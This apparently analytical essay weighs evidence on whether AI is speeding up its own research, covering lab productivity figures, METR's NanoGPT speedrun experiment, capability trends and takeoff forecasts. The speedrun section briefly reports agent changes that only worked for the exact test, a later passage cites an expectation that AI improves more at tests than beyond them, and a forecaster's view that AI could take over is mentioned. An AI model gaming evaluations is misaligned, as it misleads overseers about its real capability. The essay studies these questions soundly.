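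### What the laboratories report

Laboratories know more about their own research than outsiders do, but most of what they publish measures activity rather than the speed of research. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code vary widely in value. Claude's share of merged code, more than 80 per cent, is a weak guide to the speed of research for the same reason. As a count, that share is if anything slightly low, because programs other than Claude generated some of the remaining lines.

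The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They compared their output with Mythos Preview, the company's best model at the time, to what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an Anthropic risk report from February, mentions METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

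Even an accurate measure of one person's output would not show how much faster the whole laboratory works. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). Amdahl's law shows how this can be consistent with the larger figures. If coding took half of everyone's time and AI made it eight times as fast, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

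Anthropic's August statement is more useful than the poll for judging self-acceleration, because it is about research progress rather than how productive people feel. A twofold gain spread over the same 16 index points is about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold in every row of the table, including the one with tenfold efficiency growth.

In September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks on a scale that Epoch AI developed. At level 0 AI plays no part. At level 3 it does large pieces of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works without human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent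 of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area had reached level 5.

That is a remarkable change in six months, but Anthropic measured it itself. It built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. A person might hand a task to Claude because supervising is less tiring than doing it, even if the task takes just as long.

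Claude may lead some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to spend four years on it, so counting the fixes as four years of research saved would exaggerate the company's gain.

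OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. Such a system can still be very useful, but the time researchers spend helping it must be subtracted from the time it saves.

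OpenAI also reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026 since it began counting in January 2025. Use of Codex, its coding agent, grew over the same period. OpenAI calls such figures easy to measure but hard to interpret. It expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and says compute may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. More experiments would speed up progress less if researchers tested weaker ideas because testing them had become easy.

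### Agents against people on the NanoGPT speedrun

Anthropic tests every new model by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing certain checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. A model that does very well on slow code might still add little to code that experts have spent years improving.

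In July 2026, METR (2026) published an experiment on code of the second kind. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight high-end chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under two.

METR first estimated the cost of improvements made by people. It interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which together brought a gain of 9.8 per cent. They had spent about 140 hours on these, mostly on ideas that failed. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and discussions, then raised the estimates because they were too low for the six known records. It arrived at about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. By the same method, it estimated that the whole contest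 had taken about 1,650 hours of human work, worth about $250,000.

Six AI models then tried to improve on the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each worked alone, with continuous access to 32 chips, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running costs and experiments. METR calculated each model's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which the model and a person would achieve equal gains. The model would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

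Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their apparent gains were random variation in the timings and disappeared when METR reran their code many times. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The table gives the results for the two best models, including how those results change if METR's estimate of human costs is wrong.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
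|---|---|---|
| Speed-up after repeated tests | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Part of the speed-up that the contest's maintainer would accept | about 60% | about 50% |
| Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people need $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people need $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The maintainer liked some of the ideas. GPT-5.5 studied its own logs and found a better way to feed text to the chips, which he called the "coolest one". He rejected others, such as ending the training as soon as the model first reached the required score, because they would work only for this exact test. He described most of the changes as fiddling with settings, and GPT-5.5 alone tried about 650 variants. METR concludes that agents working alone have so far had very little effect on progress in the contest.

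The agents made gains early, but later gains were small. METR compares this to picking apples, where an agent quickly gathers the fruit it can reach but can't get the rest however long it works. So even if an agent does better than a person on a $1,000 budget, running it a hundred times won't give a laboratory a hundred times the gain, because every run finds much the same improvements.

Progress would speed up and then stall unless each new model could reach enough new improvements to replace those that earlier models had used up.

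METR's setup may have put the agents at a disadvantage. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, probably because the agents could use so many chips without waiting. METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower costs without greatly changing the horizons or the largest speed-ups. The setup also left out the usual way of working, in which a person uses AI and decides when to trust it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The step from no real gain to 1.5 per cent took less than a year, so results with these models could be quite different.

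Both human contestants in the experiment had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, including sponsored compute, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. This is evidence against a shortage of compute for experiments, but only for very small models, because a laboratory that trains the largest models can't test everything on a single chip.

People also needed about the same number of hours for each 1 per cent gain throughout the later part of the contest, while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. If the number of hours per gain really stays constant, the direct effect of A on new improvements is about 1, well above its value in most industries, and even a weak loop through AI capability would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. METR doubts that it would stay constant over a wider range, and a twofold improvement with roughly estimated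 hours is weak evidence. The pattern is still worth testing elsewhere, because the growth condition would be easier to meet if the usual assumption of rising difficulty is wrong for AI.

### Whether AI has found new ideas

Faster code might not be enough to sustain progress. An earlier note by METR (2026) sorted 77 speedrun records by the depth and origin of their ideas. Four of the records, from late 2025 and early 2026, credited an AI agent alongside a person. Two improved how the chips share or store data, one combined several steps of a calculation, and the fourth changed the training schedule. Station, the agent behind the schedule change, also discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its own settings for months.

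METR rated none of the four AI records as deep. People had invented Muon, a new method of adjusting a network's weights, during the contest, and developers later used it to train large models such as Kimi K2. Two of the later human records introduced new designs for parts of the network. But METR also says the four AI records look much like a random selection of recent human ones. Most people's contributions aren't deep either, and four cases are too few to show that AI can't produce something better. The teams didn't disclose how many attempts failed or how much people guided the agents.

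It is unclear how much AI progress depends on deep ideas. Anthropic argues that advances like the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun fits this fairly well. METR attributes a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speed-up to shallow and moderate ideas, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ones.

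In the longer history of efficiency gains, by contrast, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for. This is partly because speedrun contestants started with a transformer and kept their model small, so they already had the most valuable invention and couldn't benefit from ideas that help only at large scale. They also took ideas directly from papers or software libraries, which produced 6.7-fold of the gain. METR later estimated that an original idea took about eight times as much work as a borrowed one for each 1 per cent gain. AI might therefore speed up a laboratory considerably by applying published ideas, but it would eventually run out of them unless somebody kept inventing new ones.

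Other projects give AI more freedom. METR lists AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, which found faster versions of the basic programs that run on AI chips, and an "autoresearch" system that sped up the training of nanochat. These projects improved existing systems. The Qiushi Engine, which led the BabyLM leaderboard, came closer to finding a new learning method by changing what the network was trained to do, but the gain was small. None of these projects has yet produced a new architecture that laboratories have adopted for their largest models.

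Anthropic had Claude run an open-ended research project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The baseline was the weak model's own performance, and the target was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between baseline and target. Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 per cent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute.

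This is the best result so far for AI that invents its own methods, but people had chosen a question with a score that the agents could check repeatedly. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells. Reed would expect this from an AI that improves more at its tests than at anything outside them.

Agents have done less well at research without such a score. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished papers from a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. The original authors had answered the same questions themselves, so they were well placed to notice mistakes, but they may also have preferred their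 own approach. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every practical step of a research project and still not produce a result that experts accept.

People still do best at choosing what to try. Anthropic found moments in real research sessions when one of its staff had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged whether the person's choice or the model's suggestion was better. Mythos Preview beat the person in 64 per cent of 129 such cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025.

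This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had selected cases where people had chosen badly. In another 127 cases where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the person's choice only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, and it suggests that AI's research judgment is improving too. If this continues, human judgment will gradually limit the speed of research less.

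### Whether progress has sped up

If AI were greatly speeding up research, models should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's estimate of the longest tasks that models can complete, a combined score for mathematics, and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later models' results.

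Progress sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike in the tasks developers train them for. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures where progress sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

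Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, before coding agents were doing much research. The acceleration therefore looks like the result of a new training method, and it gives little support to the idea that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Other changes came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so it is hard to tell which contributed most. Anthropic's observation that the length of tasks models can complete now doubles every four months, down from every seven, is likewise weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

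The pace has been steady since then. Epoch AI's index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to its September 2026 analysis, while an earlier analysis estimated about 15. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Those thirteen months include almost the whole period in which Claude went from leading hardly any of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it.

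According to the calibration, fourfold annual growth in training compute should add about 9 points a year to the index, and a threefold annual gain in efficiency should add about 7. The total is 16, so the index is rising about as fast as expected without any acceleration. But a tenfold gain in efficiency with no growth in training compute would also add 15 points a year, and Ho has noted that recent models improved without much growth in training compute. The index alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, although they imply very different thresholds for self-acceleration.

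The technology writer Ramez Naam is sceptical of the laboratories' claims. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the company's models were not getting clearly better at its own research problems around the time it announced an AI research intern. Its researchers could still be running more experiments than ever, because an agent can save them time on code without getting better at research.

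A steady rise in the index is good evidence against a large acceleration, but a modest acceleration would be hard to see. Efficiency improvements add 7 points a year to the index, so if AI had made algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast for the past six months, it would have added less than 2 extra points. That is not much more than the difference between two neighbouring versions of Claude, and the points would appear only after the laboratories had trained and released the models that benefited from the work.

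## Observations that would tell the views apart

Anthropic has unreleased models and seems to be improving them faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

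This is the best evidence so far that language models are speeding up their own development, but it doesn't rule out any of the four views. A growth spurt is compatible with the limit view, and the brain-like jump view is mostly about a different kind of AI. The table shows what we would expect to see under each view. Few people who hold these views have made such specific predictions, so most entries are inferred from their arguments.

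| Observation | Self-acceleration | Limit | Brain-like jump | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability growth when compute growth slows | Holds up or quickens | Slows too | Slows for language models but not for their successor | May slow, then resumes at about the old pace |
| Research gain from each further point of capability | Rises past the level that acceleration needs | Stays below that level or soon falls back | Matters little | Changes gradually |
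| Gap between AI-research skills and broader skills | May widen, then closes as AI improves its own training | Stays wide | Wide for language models, small for their successor | Narrows gradually |
| AI-found improvements at larger scale | Mostly hold | Often fail, or need more chips to test | No clear prediction | Hold about as often as people's |
| Small-scale results from a different learning algorithm | Not needed, though AI may produce them | Promising at best, then short of chips or data | Fast learning from little experience, which few people notice | Mediocre at first, then useful at high cost |
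| Generation time | Keeps falling | Stops at a floor that training and testing set | Weeks or less for the new architecture | Falls gradually |

A slowdown in compute growth would be the clearest test between the self-acceleration and limit views. While training compute grows fourfold or more every year, rapid progress is consistent with both. If that growth stopped and capability kept improving at the same pace through several generations of models, it would be hard to argue that chips had determined the pace. One year of slow progress after the stop would be weaker evidence for the limit view, because laboratories might need time to find methods that suit smaller training runs.

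Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* already offers some evidence on the gap in skills, by comparing benchmark trends with OpenAI's records of real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's models could finish 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's benchmark trend would predict. Progress could therefore be speeding up on well-specified tests while lagging on messier work, as in a narrow acceleration. But Naam uses little Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, so the two findings are mostly about different companies.

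### Separating self-amplification from other causes

A laboratory can also speed up by buying chips, hiring people or finding a new training method, as happened with reasoning models in 2024, so the shape of the growth curve doesn't identify the cause. Epoch AI's April study found that several kinds of accelerating curve fitted the three measures that accelerated well, so it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

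Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes measuring the feedback itself. His "recursive reproduction number", R, works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = (gain in research productivity × share that gets through) ÷ added difficulty

The gain is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Some of this gain is lost in testing, review and training, and the remaining share reaches the next system. The added difficulty is how much harder the improvement makes the next improvement.

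Suppose an improvement would make research 10 per cent more productive, only half of that gain takes effect, and the next step becomes 4 per cent harder. R is then 0.5 × 10 ÷ 4 = 1.25, and each gain leads to a larger one. If the next step becomes 8 per cent harder instead, R is about 0.6 and the gains die away. Doubling the research effort would speed up progress in both cases without changing R. A laboratory can therefore progress quickly with an R below 1 or slowly with an R above 1.

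An R slightly above 1 would also be hard to notice. An extra gain can grow at most R-fold per development cycle, however many chips the laboratory has. With an R of 1.25 and six-month cycles, the gain would take at least a year and a half to double.

Feedback can matter a lot even when R is below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would with no feedback. The dates are only illustrations, since nobody has directly estimated how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder.

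Measuring one laboratory might not be enough either. Two laboratories, like software and chips, can sustain an acceleration together when neither could alone, if enough of each one's gains reach the other through published papers or staff who change jobs. A new architecture could also raise R by making new improvements available, so a stalled acceleration might start again.

METR tried to separate the causes of the speed-up at Anthropic. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but couldn't account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

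The size of the measured speed-up is uncertain. Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that without the unreleased models, the data could show a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

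Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent, the most important number, and have to rely on METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions with the reasonable worry that the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

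Even if METR is right about the cause, a pace that doubled once and then held steady would not be self-sustaining acceleration. Finding out whether the pace keeps rising will take at least another generation or two of models.

### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and feasibly share. The biggest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research budgets are split between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

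To judge efficiency, outsiders mainly need to know how much compute went into models trained since 2024, which would show how much of the recent improvement came from larger training runs. Measurements at several model sizes would also show whether better methods still depend on scale, as they seem to have before 2023.

The research gain from each point of capability is harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial of how much extra capability helps. A laboratory could, for example, give its newest model to some teams and the previous one to others, then compare their results. This would be far better than asking people how much more productive they feel. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express, but METR thinks the company's progress has only doubled.

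One proposed test of whether researchers can replace compute is to give teams random numbers of researchers and random amounts of compute. This would be expensive, so another proposal is to ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

The managers' answers probably wouldn't settle much. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weight on both inputs, doubling only the number of researchers raises research effort 1.33-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2. No manager could reliably tell these apart. The difference becomes large only with many times more researchers, which no manager has experienced. An experiment with large numbers of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would be much more informative.

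### How much one observation can change

An example with invented numbers shows how much we could learn from two more years of growth on the old trend. Suppose someone considers the self-acceleration, limit and brain-like jump views equally likely. She thinks such growth has a probability of 0.3 if the self-acceleration view is right and 0.8 under either of the others. (The continuity view is mainly about what happens when the architecture changes, so the example omits it.)

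| View | Probability before | Probability of on-trend growth | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-acceleration | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 16% |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 42% |
| Brain-like jump | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 42% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of all three, which is 0.633. The self-acceleration view loses about half of its probability. The other two views, including the jump view, gain equally and would stay equal after any number of such years, because they predict the same thing.

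METR's result favours the self-acceleration view. If a forecaster had initially given that view a one-in-three chance, and had given a doubled pace a probability of 0.6 under it and 0.1 under each of the other two views, seeing the doubled pace would raise her confidence in self-acceleration to 75 per cent. But if growth spurts and new training methods often have the same effect, the probability under each of the other views might be 0.3, and her confidence would rise only to 50 per cent. The redacted evidence about causes would help us choose between these estimates.

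### Testing for a jump

A small system that learns a new subject quickly from little experience would separate the jump view from the limit view. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing one in any two-year period is 10 per cent if the jump view is right and 2 per cent if the limit view is right. If the two views start at even odds, seeing one would raise the probability of the jump view from 50 to 83 per cent. Two years without one would lower it from 50 to 48 per cent, and it would take about sixteen years without one to lower it to a third.

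The jump view is therefore testable, but a lack of results weakens the case for it very slowly. A small group might also keep its results secret, or others might see them without recognising their importance.

Byrnes has made some claims that could turn out wrong. If no new architecture appears by 2050, that would count against his timing. A language model that built a very large company on its own would show that he was wrong about the limits of language models. Neither result would show that a brain-like AI would improve slowly once it existed.

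If a brain-like AI did impressive things and then needed hundreds of person-years of further research, that would help tell the views apart. But nobody can observe this until the architecture exists, which is too late to serve as a warning. Before then, the most relevant evidence is indirect, such as the history of language models' efficiency gains, which Byrnes accepts has some bearing on his estimate.

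Greenblatt thinks there is already evidence against an older form of the jump view. By his account, Yudkowsky expected AI to have little economic effect before the decisive system arrived, while people who expected a gradual takeoff predicted massive investment. That investment has since happened, and Greenblatt treats it as evidence of about two to one for a gradual takeoff. Evidence of that strength would lower the probability someone gives the jump view from 50 per cent to 33, or from 90 per cent to 82. The investment is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects the jump to come from an architecture that has received little of the money.

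### What current forecasts assume

Most published forecasts give a date for some level of ability without saying what kind of AI will reach it. The AI Futures Project now gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a system that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he gave a 50 per cent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group considers this level reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human ones without AI.

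After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that such a system would likely arrive in 2027. They estimate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Condition |
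|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
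| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |

The events differ, so the dates aren't directly comparable. The expert panel also answered several months before METR's report, and its members were very uncertain. Burtsev gives the panel's 25 and 75 per cent dates as 2039 and 2065.

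The AI Futures Project's forecasts mostly extend trends in language models. One method extrapolates the models' skill at choosing experiments and predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Another extrapolates AI company employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity and predicts one by mid-2028. Neither method accounts for an obstacle that only a new architecture could remove. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the project's larger model, which estimates how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) an automated programmer would require. In that model, a new architecture could only be represented as another gain in efficiency.

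The institute's panel and Metaculus ask when AI will reach a certain ability, so each forecaster gives a single date, which can be misleading because it doesn't show their opinion about architectures. Suppose human-level AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030 if language models are enough, and at any time from 2035 to 2055 if they aren't. A forecaster who puts the chance that they are enough at 55 per cent gets a median in late 2029, while one who puts it at 45 per cent gets a median in late 2036. A disagreement of ten percentage points about architectures moves the date by seven years, and neither median shows that the forecaster considers two widely separated periods plausible.

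In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that if human-level AI arrived before 2035, there was about a 65 per cent chance that language models would be the key to it. He said this estimate was not very well considered, but he found it hard to imagine going below 30 per cent or above 90. He also gave about a 10 per cent chance of a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI could fully automate AI research.

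Early dates don't imply a sudden jump. Christiano, who made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, according to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report.

If language models haven't fully automated AI research by 2030–2032, one participant in the debate between Byrnes and Greenblatt would take that as strong evidence that AI needs a new architecture. By then, further growth in compute would depend on building new chip factories, and developers would have used up the easily available text, so progress from making models bigger would become much slower.

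This marker is useful because it has a specific date and reasons behind it. But failure by 2032 would fit the limit view as well as the jump view, since a shortage of chips could also hold back a new architecture. Failure would be even weaker evidence if governments or AI companies had deliberately slowed development before then.
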